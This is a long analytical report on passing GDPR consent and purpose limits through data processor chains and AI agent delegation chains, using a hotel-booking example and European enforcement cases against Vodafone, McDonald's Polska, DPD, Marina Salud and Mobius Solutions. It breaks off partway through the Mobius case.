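# Lessons from Data Processor Chains for Passing User Consent Through AI Agents

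## Consent, data processors and AI agents: the terms and the rules

Organisations that collect personal data usually share it with other companies. A hotel, for example, may rent its reservation software from one company, which rents its servers from another, so every guest's name passes through all three. European Union law permits this if the limits on the data's use still apply to each company that receives it. The main rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, now pass data and permissions to one another in similar chains. How well companies have passed on the limits along with the data gives some idea of what to expect from agents.

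Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book three nights in Lisbon. The assistant engages a travel agent, which here means software run by a travel agency. The travel agent engages a hotel agent to find the room and a payment agent to charge the user's card. The user has diabetes and wants a refrigerator in the room for insulin, so they give permission to tell the hotel about the condition, for this booking only. A few days later, the user decides to bring a cool bag instead and withdraws that permission.

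By then, copies of the note about diabetes may be in the assistant's history, the travel agency's booking file, the hotel's reservation system and the backups of the companies that host them. The payment agent did not need the note but may have it too, if the booking record is a single block of text that every agent receives.

### What the law gives the user

The GDPR calls the user the *data subject*, the person whom the personal data are about. It defines *consent* more narrowly than everyday speech does. Under Article 4(11), in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, consent is a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing. The agency does not need it to send the hotel the user's name and dates, because it cannot perform the booking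 contract without them, and Article 6(1)(b) makes contractual necessity a separate ground. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data, such as the user's diabetes, with a list of exceptions. The exception that most plainly fits a hotel booking is explicit consent for a specified purpose. The user's consent may therefore be needed for no more than one line of the booking.

*Purpose limitation*, in Article 5(1)(b), means that an organisation may collect data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. A hotel that received the note to place a refrigerator may not use it to advertise a clinic. Under Article 7(1), an organisation that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. Article 7(3) lets the person withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting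 was. Processing that was lawful before the withdrawal stays lawful. After a withdrawal, the organisation must erase the data under Article 17(1)(b) if it has no other legal ground for keeping them. Article 19 then requires it to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to tell the person who the recipients are if the person asks.

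Article 19 requires a company to tell recipients when it erases or corrects data or restricts their processing, but not when a user only withdraws consent. A company that stops using the data but finds another legal ground for keeping them erases nothing, so it has no erasure to report. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in its 2022 ruling on the telephone company Proximus.

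### Controllers, processors and independent recipients

Who has to pass on a withdrawal of consent depends on each company's legal role in the chain. A *controller* decides why and how data is processed (the "purposes and means"). A *processor* is a separate organisation that processes the data for a controller and on its instructions, and a *sub-processor* is a processor that another processor engages. Organisations that decide the purposes and means together are *joint controllers*. The GDPR calls anyone who receives the data a *recipient*, including processors. An *independent recipient* uses the data for its own purposes, which makes it a controller in its own right.

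The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national supervisory authorities, the public bodies that enforce data protection law. Its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) base a company's role on what it does with the data, regardless of the label in its contract. In one example, a travel agency sends its customers' data to airlines, hotels and excursion organisers so that each can provide its part of the trip. Each company, including the agency, is a controller for its own service, and none is a processor for another. In a second example, an agency, an airline and a hotel chain set up a common booking platform, agree on what it will store and who will have access, and share customer data for joint marketing. They become joint controllers for the platform and the marketing but remain separate controllers for everything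 else they do with the data.

A travel agency can also be a processor. An EU institution had hired one to arrange staff travel, and the agency insisted that it was a separate controller, citing an earlier version of the first example. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, disagreed in a letter to the institution, *Relationship with travel agency* (2020), because the institution had outsourced a task it could have done itself, so the travellers dealt with the agency only through their employer. The EDPS agreed that a hotel or airline that receives the data from an agency is a separate controller. According to the letter, an organisation keeps more control over data it sends to a processor, because the law itself restricts what a processor may do with them. With a separate controller, the sender has to negotiate any such restriction and will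 find it harder to enforce.

The trip contains both kinds of chain. The user books privately, so the agency and the hotel are separate controllers. The hotel relies on a chain of processors, made up of the company that supplies its reservation software and the company that hosts that software. A withdrawal of consent reaches each of these companies by a different route. Lawyers disagree about which role the operator of an AI agent has.

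| Role | In the trip | How the withdrawal gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The hotel, for its own guests' data | The user tells the hotel |
| Joint controller | The agency and the hotel, if they ran a common platform | The user may go to either one (Article 26(3)), and the two arrange between themselves who does what |
| Processor | The supplier of the hotel's reservation software | The hotel instructs the supplier to delete the note, and the supplier must comply |
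| Sub-processor | The company that hosts the software | The supplier passes the instruction on under its own contract with the host |
| Independent recipient | The hotel, from the travel agency's side | The agency notifies the hotel that it has erased the note (Article 19) |

The last of these routes is the weakest, because the agency can notify the hotel but has no power to instruct it. The hotel decides whether to delete the note based on its reading of its own legal position. It may, for instance, believe it needs the note to defend itself against a claim, which Article 17(3)(e) accepts as a reason to keep data.

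### Article 28, link by link

The law is far more prescriptive within a processor chain. Article 28 of the GDPR regulates every link, and the hotel's own suppliers can illustrate how.

The hotel may engage only a processor that offers *sufficient guarantees* that its technical and organisational measures will meet the requirements of the GDPR (Article 28(1)). The processor's expertise, reliability and resources are all relevant, and the EDPB counts only guarantees that the processor can demonstrate to the controller's satisfaction. The hotel has to check these guarantees again at suitable intervals for as long as it uses the processor.

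The two companies then need a binding written contract, the *processing agreement* (Article 28(3) and (9)), which sets out the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, and the kinds of data and data subjects. The EDPB expects the agreement to do more than restate the GDPR. If health data are involved, for example, it should state which kind. Without an agreement, both controller and processor are in breach, although fines for this are rare. A small hotel that accepts a large supplier's standard terms is fully responsible for them, despite its weak bargaining position.

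Under the agreement, the processor may act only on the hotel's *documented instructions* (Article 28(3)(a)), unless EU or national law requires it to do something else, in which case it must normally warn the hotel first. If the processor thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, it must tell the hotel immediately. If it uses the guests' data for its own purposes, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that use, with a controller's liabilities. The EDPB gives the example of a marketing company that receives a client's customer database to run advertisements, then uses the database to develop its own business.

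The software supplier needs the hotel's prior written authorization before it brings in a hosting company (Article 28(2)). This can be *specific*, for one named company and one task, or *general*, in which case the supplier must tell the hotel about every addition or replacement early enough for it to object. According to the EDPB, a request for specific authorization counts as refused if the hotel doesn't answer, but under a general authorization the hotel has in effect agreed to a change if it doesn't object by the deadline. The supplier must point out each change to the hotel, so updating a list on a website is not enough. Article 28 has no rule for what happens after an objection. The EDPB leaves this to the contract, which might set a period for deciding whether to end the processing.

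The supplier must then impose the same data protection obligations on the host by contract (Article 28(4)). The obligations need only be the same in substance, and the EDPB advises against copying in duties that cannot apply to the host's part of the work. If the host fails to meet its obligations, the supplier remains fully liable to the hotel. Each company in the middle of a chain is therefore liable to the company that hired it for the failures of its own suppliers, which gives it a reason to choose them with care.

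The hotel has a right to information and to *audits*, including inspections, so that it can check all this (Article 28(3)(h)). The supplier's contract with the host must make the host subject to the same right. The hotel has the final say on the auditor. The parties may settle who pays, but the EDPB warns against fees so high that nobody would use the right. The processor also has to help when a guest exercises a legal right (Article 28(3)(e)), which may mean just forwarding the request or may mean finding and extracting the data. The hotel's deadline for answering the guest stays the same even when the data are on another company's servers.

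At the end of the service, the processor must delete or return all the data, as the hotel chooses, and destroy any remaining copies unless EU or national law requires it to store them (Article 28(3)(g)). This comes too late to help the user with diabetes much, because the service is the hotel's software contract, which may run for ten years, rather than the three-night stay. The limit "for this booking only" binds the supplier sooner only if the hotel turns it into an instruction, such as to delete all health notes at check-out.

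The same applies to consent, a word that does not occur in Article 28. The controller passes its instructions down the processor chain, and the hosting company does not need to know that the user consented or to what. The host therefore does not have to judge consents it never saw, but everything further down the chain depends on whether the hotel correctly translated the user's wishes into instructions.

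### Opinion 22/2024

Article 28 does not specify how far down the chain of processors the controller itself must check. The Danish supervisory authority asked the EDPB about this in July 2024, because a joint investigation of public bodies' use of cloud services had left the extent of some duties unclear. The EDPB answered three months later in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024).

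The EDPB concluded that, however low the risk, the controller should have the name, address, contact person and role of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times. The processor has to supply this information unprompted and keep it up to date. The EDPB acknowledges that Article 28 does not state such a duty explicitly, and infers it largely from what a controller could not do without the information. A controller that does not know who has the data cannot name the recipients to a data subject who asks, as the Court of Justice has required since a 2023 ruling on the Austrian postal service. It also cannot tell the recipients about an erasure or react quickly to a data breach. A footnote adds that the controller may have to reach the next company in the chain directly if the one before it becomes insolvent or stops answering.

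The controller must also always verify the guarantees of the whole chain, but the depth of the check may vary with the risk. It can rely on what its processor reports and must ask for more information if the report looks incomplete or inaccurate, or if the processing is high-risk.

The EDPB asks for less on contracts and does not require the controller to collect every sub-processing contract routinely. The controller decides case by case whether to ask for a copy, but it should ask when it has doubts (for example, after a breach at the sub-processor) and should have a process for checking a sample. A copy can help the controller show compliance, but the EDPB adds that contract clauses alone do not prove that anyone carries them out.

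The Business Software Alliance, a trade body, objected that the end-to-end requirement was "unrealistic" for cloud providers and their customers and would bring no real improvement in protection, according to *All the way down, as the EDPB highlights its high expectations*, a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer. The commentary also reports the view that the GDPR placed duties directly on processors so that responsibility would not pass all the way up the chain to the controller. Ruth Boardman of the law firm Bird & Bird, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks disclosure on this scale is possible only through automated online portals. She thinks it is probably out of reach for small firms, which often rent much of their software and so stand at the top of long chains. She also notes that controllers can do their part only if processors give them the information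 and tools.

The complaint about cost is hard to dismiss. The claim that protection would not improve is weaker, at least for withdrawals of consent, because a hotel that does not know who hosts its guests' data has to trust that a deletion instruction reached the host. A complete list of names would not ensure deletion, though. Because the opinion concerns processors, it gives the travel agency no new power over the hotel.

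### Agents, principals and delegation chains

An *AI agent* is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools or other services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, does not count a chatbot that only produces text as an agent. Agents can also accept less explicit instructions than ordinary software. When a user clicks a button, the service gets a clear sign of what they want and can record it. An agent may instead receive a forwarded email thread, or a photograph of an invoice with a spoken comment, and have to infer how much the user meant to permit.

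The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. For agents, *authorization* is the principal's permission to take certain actions or use certain data. This differs from a controller's approval of a sub-processor. A *delegation chain* is the sequence by which authorization passes from one agent to the next, for example from a user to an assistant, then to a travel agent, and then to hotel and payment agents. South considers these chains risky because they lack clear mechanisms for narrowing the authorization at each step. Agents also often act indistinguishably from their users, so nobody can tell afterwards which of the two did what. South proposes explicit delegation, in which the agent proves what the user allowed it to do and remains identifiable as an agent.

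The delegation chain resembles a processor chain, and the EDPB compares a processor's work on behalf of a controller to the legal concept of delegation. But the two chains differ in who heads them. A processor chain is headed by a controller, usually an organisation, which has a legal duty to account for what happens below it. The data subject is normally not a party to the contracts. In the trip, the user heads the delegation chain as both principal and data subject, and has no audit department and no contract with the hotel's hosting company.

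### Permission to act and permission to use data

Consent to data processing and authorization to act are easy to confuse, partly because engineers use the word "consent" for both. OAuth is a widely used standard by which a user lets one application act in another. The user sees a request and approves it, in what South and others call a user consent flow, but the user is granting authorization. The application then receives an *access token*, a digital credential that a service accepts as proof of permission. The token's *scope* is the set of operations and resources it permits.

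A user can authorize an action without consenting to the use of their data, and vice versa. Suppose the user tells the assistant to book and pay for any hotel under 150 euros a night, and doesn't mention their diabetes, which the assistant knows about from an earlier conversation. The agents are authorized to book and pay. Their token may even let them write in the hotel's special-requests field, but they have no consent to put health data there. Or suppose the user agrees to let the hotel hold the note about diabetes while it checks for a room with a refrigerator, but wants to see the price before anyone books. The hotel has consent to hold the note, but an agent that charges the card at that point acts without authorization.

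The two kinds of permission also end differently. *Revocation* cancels a token or other credential, after which the service should refuse the agent's requests. *Withdrawal* means that the user takes back consent, and it concerns data the hotel may already hold. Revoking every token in the trip would not remove the diabetes note from any database.

### What "worked in practice" would mean

The user's limits on that note work in practice only if four conditions are met. The limit has to *arrive*, meaning the hotel receives the words "for this booking only" along with the medical condition, and the companies behind the hotel receive an equivalent instruction. The companies have to *obey* it, so that nobody copies the note into a permanent guest profile or a mailing list. Somebody has to be able to *prove* to an outsider later what the user agreed to and what happened to the data. And the user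 has to be able to *withdraw* consent, so that companies delete every copy that no law requires them to keep, without the user first having to find out who holds one.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A processing agreement with every required clause shows that a limit arrived in writing, but not that anyone obeyed it. A hotel that follows the limit exactly but keeps no record cannot prove this to a supervisory authority. The consent record at the top of a chain can be in order while a host two links down still has the note in a backup. Evidence about one part should therefore count only for that part. A fine over a missing contract is evidence of whether limits arrive, and a measurement of what a website transmits after a visitor has refused is evidence of whether companies obey them.

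## Fines and orders over processors and sub-processors

Supervisory authorities in Europe regularly fine companies for breaking the GDPR, but seldom for a missing processing agreement. The law firm CMS records published fines in its GDPR Enforcement Tracker. On 1 March 2026, the tracker held 2,685 fines with a known amount and date, worth about 6.11 billion euros in total, according to CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026). CMS sorts these fines into nine types of violation and counts "only very few" under "insufficient data processing agreement".

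The total amount fined is a poor guide to how authorities treat processor chains. The ten largest fines, nine of them Irish, add up to 4.2 billion euros, more than two thirds of the total, and CMS files none of them under processing agreements. Without those ten, the average fine falls from 2.28 million euros to about 0.7 million.

### Why the count is too low

CMS files each fine in its GDPR Enforcement Tracker under only one type, so a case about processors can end up under another heading. For example, the *MARINA SALUD, S.A* entry lists only Article 28 but is filed under "non-compliance with general data processing principles". The *McDonald’s Polska Sp. z o.o* entry has the same label, although it cites Article 28(1).

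Searching by article misses cases too, so a correct count requires reading the decisions. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *DPD Polska sp. z o.o* entry has the processing-agreement label but does not list Article 28, although the Polish authority found a breach of Article 28(3). McDonald's processor has its own entry in the tracker, *24/7 Communication Sp. z o.o*, with neither the label nor the article, although part of that fine was for a missing sub-processing agreement.

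The tracker also covers only fines that authorities make public. The national figures in the EDPB's annual report for 2025 add up to 2,161 fines issued that year (EDPB, 2026), but CMS's count rose by only 440 between its 2025 and 2026 editions. Many of the missing fines are probably small. Slovakia issued 542 fines in 2025, more than any other country, and they averaged about 865 euros. CMS has full details for at most 106 Slovak fines from all eight years, because Slovakia ranks below the fourth-place country, which has 106.

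Four fines on TikTok, Google and SHEIN, listed by the security company Surfshark (2026), make up about 1 billion of the roughly 1.15 billion euros in fines that authorities imposed in 2025. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) says the actual number of cases is probably "significantly higher" than the number it records. It also says that in some countries publication is itself a sanction, which helps explain why authorities differ so much in what they publish.

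The published cases therefore cannot show how often processor chains fail, but they do show in some detail how a chain fails and who is penalized. The cases below all concern processor chains, not chains of independent controllers.

### Contracts that nobody checked

In 2025, Vodafone's German company received the largest of these fines. It sells phone contracts partly through shops run by partner agencies, which are its processors. According to the EDPB's *German Federal SA* (2025), the agencies trade under the Vodafone brand, follow its instructions, use hardware and software it supplies, and handle customer data under processing agreements. Employees at some agencies nevertheless invented contracts or altered existing ones at the customers' expense. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), fined Vodafone 15 million euros under Article 28(1) for not adequately reviewing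 and monitoring the agencies. A second fine of 30 million euros, for weak authentication in Vodafone's customer portal and hotline, did not concern its processors.

Information from outside, rather than a customer's complaint, prompted the investigation. Vodafone cooperated, paid both fines, changed how it selects and audits agencies, and stopped working with those it had identified as fraudulent. The agencies had received the limits on the data through contracts and instructions, but some employees did not obey them, and Vodafone's checks were too weak to control the risk. The commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, added that companies often fail to monitor their processors adequately. This is an experienced regulator's impression, and she gave no figures to support it.

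McDonald's Polska also had a processing agreement with 24/7 Communication, the public relations firm it hired to handle its restaurants' staff schedules. According to *Both controller and processor are responsible for the protection of personal data* (2025), a notice from the Polish supervisory authority, UODO, McDonald's relied on the firm's earlier publicity work and never verified that it could keep data secure. A misconfigured server then exposed a copy of the scheduling database in a public directory. The file contained names, working hours and national identity numbers, or passport numbers for staff without a national identity number. McDonald's discovered the exposure and reported it to UODO.

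The agreement provided for audits and inspections, but McDonald's did not carry them out. Only 24/7 could configure the system. McDonald's could have had administrator access but never asked for it. 24/7 did not consider the scheduling module its responsibility. UODO replied that the law imposes the duty to secure data, and that no reading of a contract can remove it. Neither company had analysed the risks. 24/7 had also brought in another company without a sub-processing agreement, and signed one only after the breach, while UODO was investigating.

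UODO fined McDonald's PLN 16,932,657 and 24/7 Communication PLN 183,858, a ratio of 92 to 1. EDPB's *Polish SA* (2025) breaks the sums down in euros:

- McDonald's paid about 3.23 million for poor security and system design, 388,000 for choosing a processor without sufficient guarantees, and 404,000 for not involving its data protection officer.
- 24/7 Communication paid 22,400 for its own security failures, 11,200 for not involving its data protection officer, and 10,080 for the missing sub-processing agreement.

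The missing contract at the bottom of the chain drew the smallest fine of any violation in the case. CMS listed the decision as only partially final in May 2026.

After the breach, McDonald's replaced the identity and passport numbers in the system with internal staff numbers. If it had done so earlier, the same careless processor would have exposed much less. Similarly, the payment agent in the Lisbon trip cannot leak a note about diabetes that it never received.

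Poland divided a penalty in a similar way in 2022, after a data breach at the energy supplier Fortum. *Polish SA* (Dissent, 2022), a blogger's repost of a notice from the EDPB's website, cites both the choice of processor and the terms of the agreement. Fortum had to pay PLN 4,911,732, about 20 times the PLN 250,135 its processor had to pay.

Croatia's supervisory authority, AZOP, found two failures of oversight at one telecommunications operator (*Administrative Fine of EUR 4.5 Million Imposed on a Telecommunications Operator*, 2025). The operator had hired a telemarketing company without checking its security, and the company lacked even basic measures. It had also given a software maintenance company in Serbia, part of the same corporate group, full administrator access to a customer database with 847,862 records. Standard contractual clauses, the EU's model terms for sending data abroad,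 covered this access until 27 December 2022. The operator then signed no new clauses but kept transferring data. AZOP opened the case on its own initiative. The fine of 4.5 million euros also covers unrelated violations, such as copying employees' identity cards, and the notice gives no breakdown.

A controller may also be fined for a sub-processor's failure. Orange Bank in Spain used the phone company Orange Espagne as a processor for unpaid debts on mobile devices, and Orange Espagne in turn used Marktel. Attackers hit Marktel with ransomware and obtained customers' data, including some insufficiently encrypted bank account numbers. Spain's supervisory authority, the AEPD, fined Orange Bank 200,000 euros because the bank was the controller of the data and had lost control over them, according to the consultancy 2B Advice's *These are the highest GDPR fines in April 2025* (2025). The legal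 ground was the general duty of confidentiality in Article 5(1)(f), so a search for Article 28 would miss this case too.

### Links with no written contract

In February 2026 UODO announced fines of more than PLN 11 million on the courier company DPD Polska. DPD used outside carriers to move parcels between its branches and had no processing agreements with them. It argued that it needed none because moving parcels is transport, not processing of personal data. UODO disagreed because the carriers also had to help load and unload the parcels, which gave them access to the names and addresses on the labels (UODO, *GDPR breach by a courier company*, 2026). It fined DPD PLN 6.251 million for the missing agreements. UODO found the problem during an inspection of the company's delivery services, and its notice mentions no data breach or complaint.

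DPD paid a further PLN 5.209 million for weak organisational measures, including the way it authorized its own staff to handle data. When new employees passed the test in an online data protection course, the system generated a document that resembled an authorization but lacked the employee's name and the signature of anyone granting it. UODO refused to treat such a file as a decision by the controller. That reasoning concerns employees, but software that lets one AI agent automatically authorize another raises a similar question about whether anyone decided to grant the permission.

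In a much smaller Spanish case, a customer complained to the AEPD that a courier had left a parcel with an unknown person. The merchant had hired a transport company, Fourth Party Logistics (FPL), which had passed the job to an unrelated firm, Bee Logistics. FPL admitted that its contract with Bee was only verbal, and it produced no paperwork for the companies in its own group that carried out most of its deliveries. The AEPD fined FPL 120,000 euros for the missing written contract and for subcontracting without the merchant's authorization. *Your parcel's with a neighbour*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, describes the decision as new because the AEPD treated the contract with a sub-processor as the processor's own legal duty, not just as a promise to the controller.

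A controller can be fined because its processor failed to arrange a contract with a subcontractor in another country. In 2021 the AEPD fined a multinational company 2 million euros because its processor used a subcontractor in Peru without any contract terms to protect the customer data it sent there, according to Mondaq's *Spanish Data Protection Authority Issues Highest GDPR Fine To Date*.

### Sub-processors that the controller had not approved

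Marina Salud, a private company, had run public health services around the Spanish town of Dénia since 2009 under a concession from the Valencian regional government. The region's health department was the controller of the patients' data and Marina Salud its processor. The company did not get the department's authorization before hiring outside suppliers for the IT systems used in medical care. The department repeatedly asked to see the contracts, and Marina Salud refused, even during an official inspection. The department complained to Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, which fined the company 500,000 euros in 2025. 2B Advice's account stresses that the data was sensitive, including health and genetic information, and that the AEPD considered the violation to continue for as long as the controller remained uninformed.

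Of these cases, only this one began because a controller tried to supervise its processor. Under the EDPB's Opinion 22/2024, the department should have received the suppliers' names without asking. In practice, it needed a public authority to enforce its right to the information. A controller that never asks would not discover such a problem.

Denmark has handled a similar violation without a fine. Several municipalities had hired the software company EG to run their financial system, and EG used ServiceNow for its service desk and updates. The municipalities' agreement with EG did not list ServiceNow as an approved sub-processor. According to *Danish Privacy Regulator*, a blog post by the privacy software seller Clarip, the Danish authority concluded that EG had no right to send ServiceNow the data. EG therefore also had no right to let the data leave the EU, and ServiceNow could not guarantee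 that the data would stay there. The authority publicly criticised EG and took no further action.

In January 2026 the same authority turned to controllers, expressing "serious criticism" of 51 municipalities that used Google's Chromebook laptops in schools. The case concerned Google's sub-processors outside the EU. According to *Nytt om personvern* (2026), in the Norwegian legal journal Lov&Data, the authority reasoned that a controller may not lawfully buy and use a product if it cannot establish what processing takes place. The duty therefore applies from the moment of purchase, when a municipality can still choose another supplier. The authority again imposed no fine.

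### What the cases have in common

The table sets out the main cases. "Not reported" means that the published accounts are silent on the point.

| Case | How the inquiry began | Contract | Checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Germany (2025) | Information from outside | In place | Inadequate | Controller: €15 million |
| McDonald's Polska (2025) | Controller reported a breach | In place with the processor, missing with the sub-processor | Audit rights unused | Controller: €4.02 million; processor: €43,680 |
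| Croatian telecom operator (2025) | Authority's own initiative | Clauses with the Serbian processor had lapsed | None before hiring the telemarketer | Controller: €4.5 million, including other violations |
| Orange Bank (2025) | Ransomware attack on the sub-processor | In place between processor and sub-processor | Not reported | Controller: €200,000 |
| DPD Polska (2026) | Inspection | Missing | Not reported | Controller: €2.68 million, over half for the missing agreements |
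| FPL, Spanish parcel firm | Customer's complaint | Verbal only | Not reported | Processor: €120,000 |
| Marina Salud (2025) | Controller's complaint | Withheld from the controller | Controller asked, processor refused | Processor: €500,000 |
| EG and ServiceNow | Not reported | Sub-processor not on the approved list | Not reported | Processor: criticism |

In the three cases where criminals or strangers obtained data in bulk, or employees misused it, a contract was in place at or near the point of failure. Vodafone had agreements with its agencies, McDonald's with 24/7 Communication, and Orange Espagne with Marktel. DPD, the biggest case without any contract, involved no reported harm to a customer. A signed agreement was clearly not enough. In the two cases with the fullest accounts, Vodafone and McDonald's, nobody checked whether the processor kept to it. These cases don't show that contracts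 are useless, because a list of fines leaves out chains in which a contract prevented a problem.

Few of the inquiries began with a search for defects in the chain. Two started with a security incident and one with information from outside. The only data subject whose complaint led to a fine had lost a parcel and probably knew nothing about the verbal contract behind the delivery. CMS likewise names complaints as one of the main drivers of enforcement and security incidents as a frequent starting point for wider scrutiny. A missing contract that causes no visible damage leads to neither a complaint nor a security incident. The Polish inspection of DPD and the Croatian investigation are the only cases here in which an authority found such defects on its own initiative.

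Controllers in the table had to pay about 26.4 million euros and processors about 0.66 million, a ratio of 40 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference in blame, because the larger totals include other violations and because authorities take a company's turnover into account. McDonald's, for example, is much bigger than a Polish public relations firm. Controllers were fined when they had chosen or supervised a processor badly, while processors were fined alone when they had acted without the controller's permission, as Marina Salud and FPL did by bringing in other processors. The French fine on Mobius Solutions, a processor that used a client's data for its own purposes, also fits this pattern.

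None of the sanctions in the table fell on a sub-processor, although the failure at Orange Bank happened at one. Individuals at the far end of a chain are occasionally fined. In the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 3203* entry, a sub-agent in door-to-door sales was fined 2,415 euros for introducing an unauthorized tool that the agents used to share customers' data on their private phones. The other agents received only a reprimand.

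Distributing fines this way gives controllers a reason to supervise everyone below them in the chain. It would not work where a private user heads a chain of AI agents, because nobody would fine, for example, a traveller for failing to audit a hotel's software. One of the companies that run the agents would have to face the threat of fines instead.

The cases also cover only part of what makes a user's limits work in practice. DPD and FPL are about whether limits are passed on in writing, Vodafone is about whether people obey them, and Marina Salud is about whether anyone can prove where the data went. None concerns a withdrawal of consent that failed to reach a processor. This may be because such failures are rare, but they are also nearly impossible for the person concerned to notice.

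### What the small number of fines could mean

The simplest explanation for so few fines would be that most companies comply. The Danish national audit office tested this for the public sector in Rigsrevisionen's *Outsourcede persondata* (2020). It examined 148 IT systems for which ministries and one region had outsourced the storage of sensitive or confidential data. Because it started from the systems and not from complaints, its results say something about how common the failures were:

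- For 14% of the systems, or about 21, there was no processing agreement.
- For 58%, the public body had not assessed the risks before it signed an agreement.
- For 23%, it had never checked on the processor. Where it had, 40% of the checks had no documented follow-up.
- Among systems with sub-processors, 24% had some that the public body did not know about.

Danish law had required risk assessments, agreements and supervision since 2000, long before the GDPR. The report also describes how the municipality of Roskilde lost more than 80,000 documents from its health and care system in 2018, after a server failed at an unfamiliar sub-processor in India. The processor, KMD, had made a technical error, so there was no proper backup.

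These figures make general compliance an unlikely explanation for the small number of fines, at least among Danish public bodies at that time. They are six years old and come from one country, and companies may behave differently from ministries. But about 21 missing agreements in one audit is a lot compared with the "very few" fines that CMS has found across Europe in eight years.

Poor detection fits the evidence better. The same audit found that the Danish authority had completed only 8 inspections of public bodies and 14 of private companies since the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The auditors concluded that the risk of being caught, and therefore the deterrent effect, was relatively low. Most of the fined cases came to light through an accident or someone outside the authority, which also suggests poor detection. Measuring detection properly would require knowing how many inspections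 looked at processor contracts and what share of them found defects. In a random sample, a low share would support compliance, while a high share would show that violations are common and authorities rarely look. The Danish audit comes close to such a sample, but there is no published equivalent for companies across the EU.

The EDPB counts 2,161 fines and CMS counts 440, so there are certainly some fines that outsiders cannot see. We cannot tell from these totals whether the unseen fines concern processors, because the EDPB breaks its figures down by country and not by the article violated. Germany alone reported 499 fines in 2025, and any number of them could be about Article 28. A breakdown by article would settle the question, and the national authorities should already have the data, since every decision has to name the provision the company violated.

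The remaining explanation is that authorities correct problems without fining anyone. They can warn or reprimand a company, order it to comply, or restrict or ban the processing. The campaign group noyb, which files many complaints itself and wants tougher enforcement, calculated from EDPB statistics that only 1.3% of the cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) gives rates ranging from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, with Poland at 0.18%. noyb sees this as evidence of weak political will. Its figures do not separate cases resolved in other ways from cases the authorities dropped, and they do not show processors separately.

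Denmark shows how a count of fines can mislead. Danish law does not allow the data protection authority to impose administrative fines, so courts impose them (GDPR, recital 151). Denmark reported only two fines in 2025, yet its authority has formally criticised EG and, in a single decision, 51 municipalities. Inspections can also lead to corrections without a formal sanction. During the audit, public bodies signed agreements for a third of the systems that had lacked one.

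An order can sometimes do more for the people concerned than a fine. In November 2025 the Belgian authority fined the data broker Infobel 40,000 euros for reselling personal data without being able to demonstrate valid consent, a decision now under appeal. It also ordered Infobel to erase the data for which it had no valid legal basis and to tell the recipients that the legal ground it had relied on was invalid. Infobel is a controller, so this was not a processor chain, but the order requires a correction to follow the same route as the data. The number of such orders issued to processors, and whether companies further down the chain then delete any data, would be a better measure of user protection than the number of fines, but the EDPB's table for 2025 counts only fines.

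## Decisions on using data beyond the agreed purpose

A processor can have a valid contract and good security and still use a client's data for something the client never agreed to. For example, it may be tempted to use the data to improve its own service, since the data are already on its servers and the client may benefit too. European authorities have examined this in detail in two cases involving processor chains, one about a marketing company that worked for a music streaming service and one about Microsoft's office software.

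### The compatibility test

The controller tells the data subject the purpose, and the processing agreement turns that purpose into instructions for the processor. The processor can still decide many things itself, such as which hardware to use or the details of how to organise security. Only the controller can decide the purposes and the types of data.

A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose can rely on the data subject's consent or on EU or national law that provides for the new use. Otherwise it has to establish that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider, but the list is not exhaustive and does not weight them, so two careful controllers could reach different results.

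Suppose the supplier of the Lisbon hotel's reservation software sells many hotels a feature that assigns rooms automatically, and asks to use guests' special requests to improve it. One of those requests is the note about diabetes and the refrigerator.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Applied to the note |
|---|---|
| Link between the original and the new purpose | Weak: both involve assigning rooms, but the guest gave the note for one stay, and the feature would serve other hotels |
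| Context, especially the relationship between data subject and controller | The guest expected hotel staff to read the note and has probably never heard of the software supplier |
| Nature of the data | Health data, which have special protection |
| Possible consequences for the data subject | Often none, but every further copy of the note is one more that could leak |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation | The supplier could replace names with codes, though the text of a note may still identify someone |

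The hotel should refuse. Even a favourable result would not be enough, because health data also need an exception under Article 9, and the guest's explicit consent covered only the booking. A monthly count of refrigerator requests, without names or reasons, might serve the supplier nearly as well and would be much easier to justify.

The hotel has to apply the test, since the supplier may not choose new purposes for a client's data. The trade news site PPC Land cites January 2022 guidance from CNIL, the French supervisory authority. Under that guidance, a processor may reuse data for its own purposes only with the controller's explicit authorization, and it then becomes the controller for that use. If the processor reuses the data without asking, the original controller has no chance to apply the test.

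### Mobius Solutions and Deezer

Deezer, a French music streaming company, hired Mobius Solutions in 2016 to personalise its marketing campaigns. Mobius, an Israeli company that trades as Optimove, hosted and analysed data on Deezer's users and grouped them by demographic traits and listening habits. Under the contract, Mobius had "no rights to this data" and could use it only to provide the agreed services, according to PPC Land's account of the full decision. Mobius had to delete all the data when the contract ended on 1 December 2020.

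By then there was a second copy, which Mobius employees had made in April 2019 by copying the data from the live system to a separate environment without anonymising them. In November 2022, Deezer notified CNIL that its users' data had appeared on the dark web and named its former processor as the probable source. The data included names, ages, email addresses and listening habits, and about 9.8 million of the people affected were in France. Mobius deleted its copy only on 1 October 2023, almost three years after the contract had ended.

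CNIL fined Mobius 1 million euros in December 2025. According to CNIL's *Data breach* (2025), its notice on the case, the company had committed three breaches:

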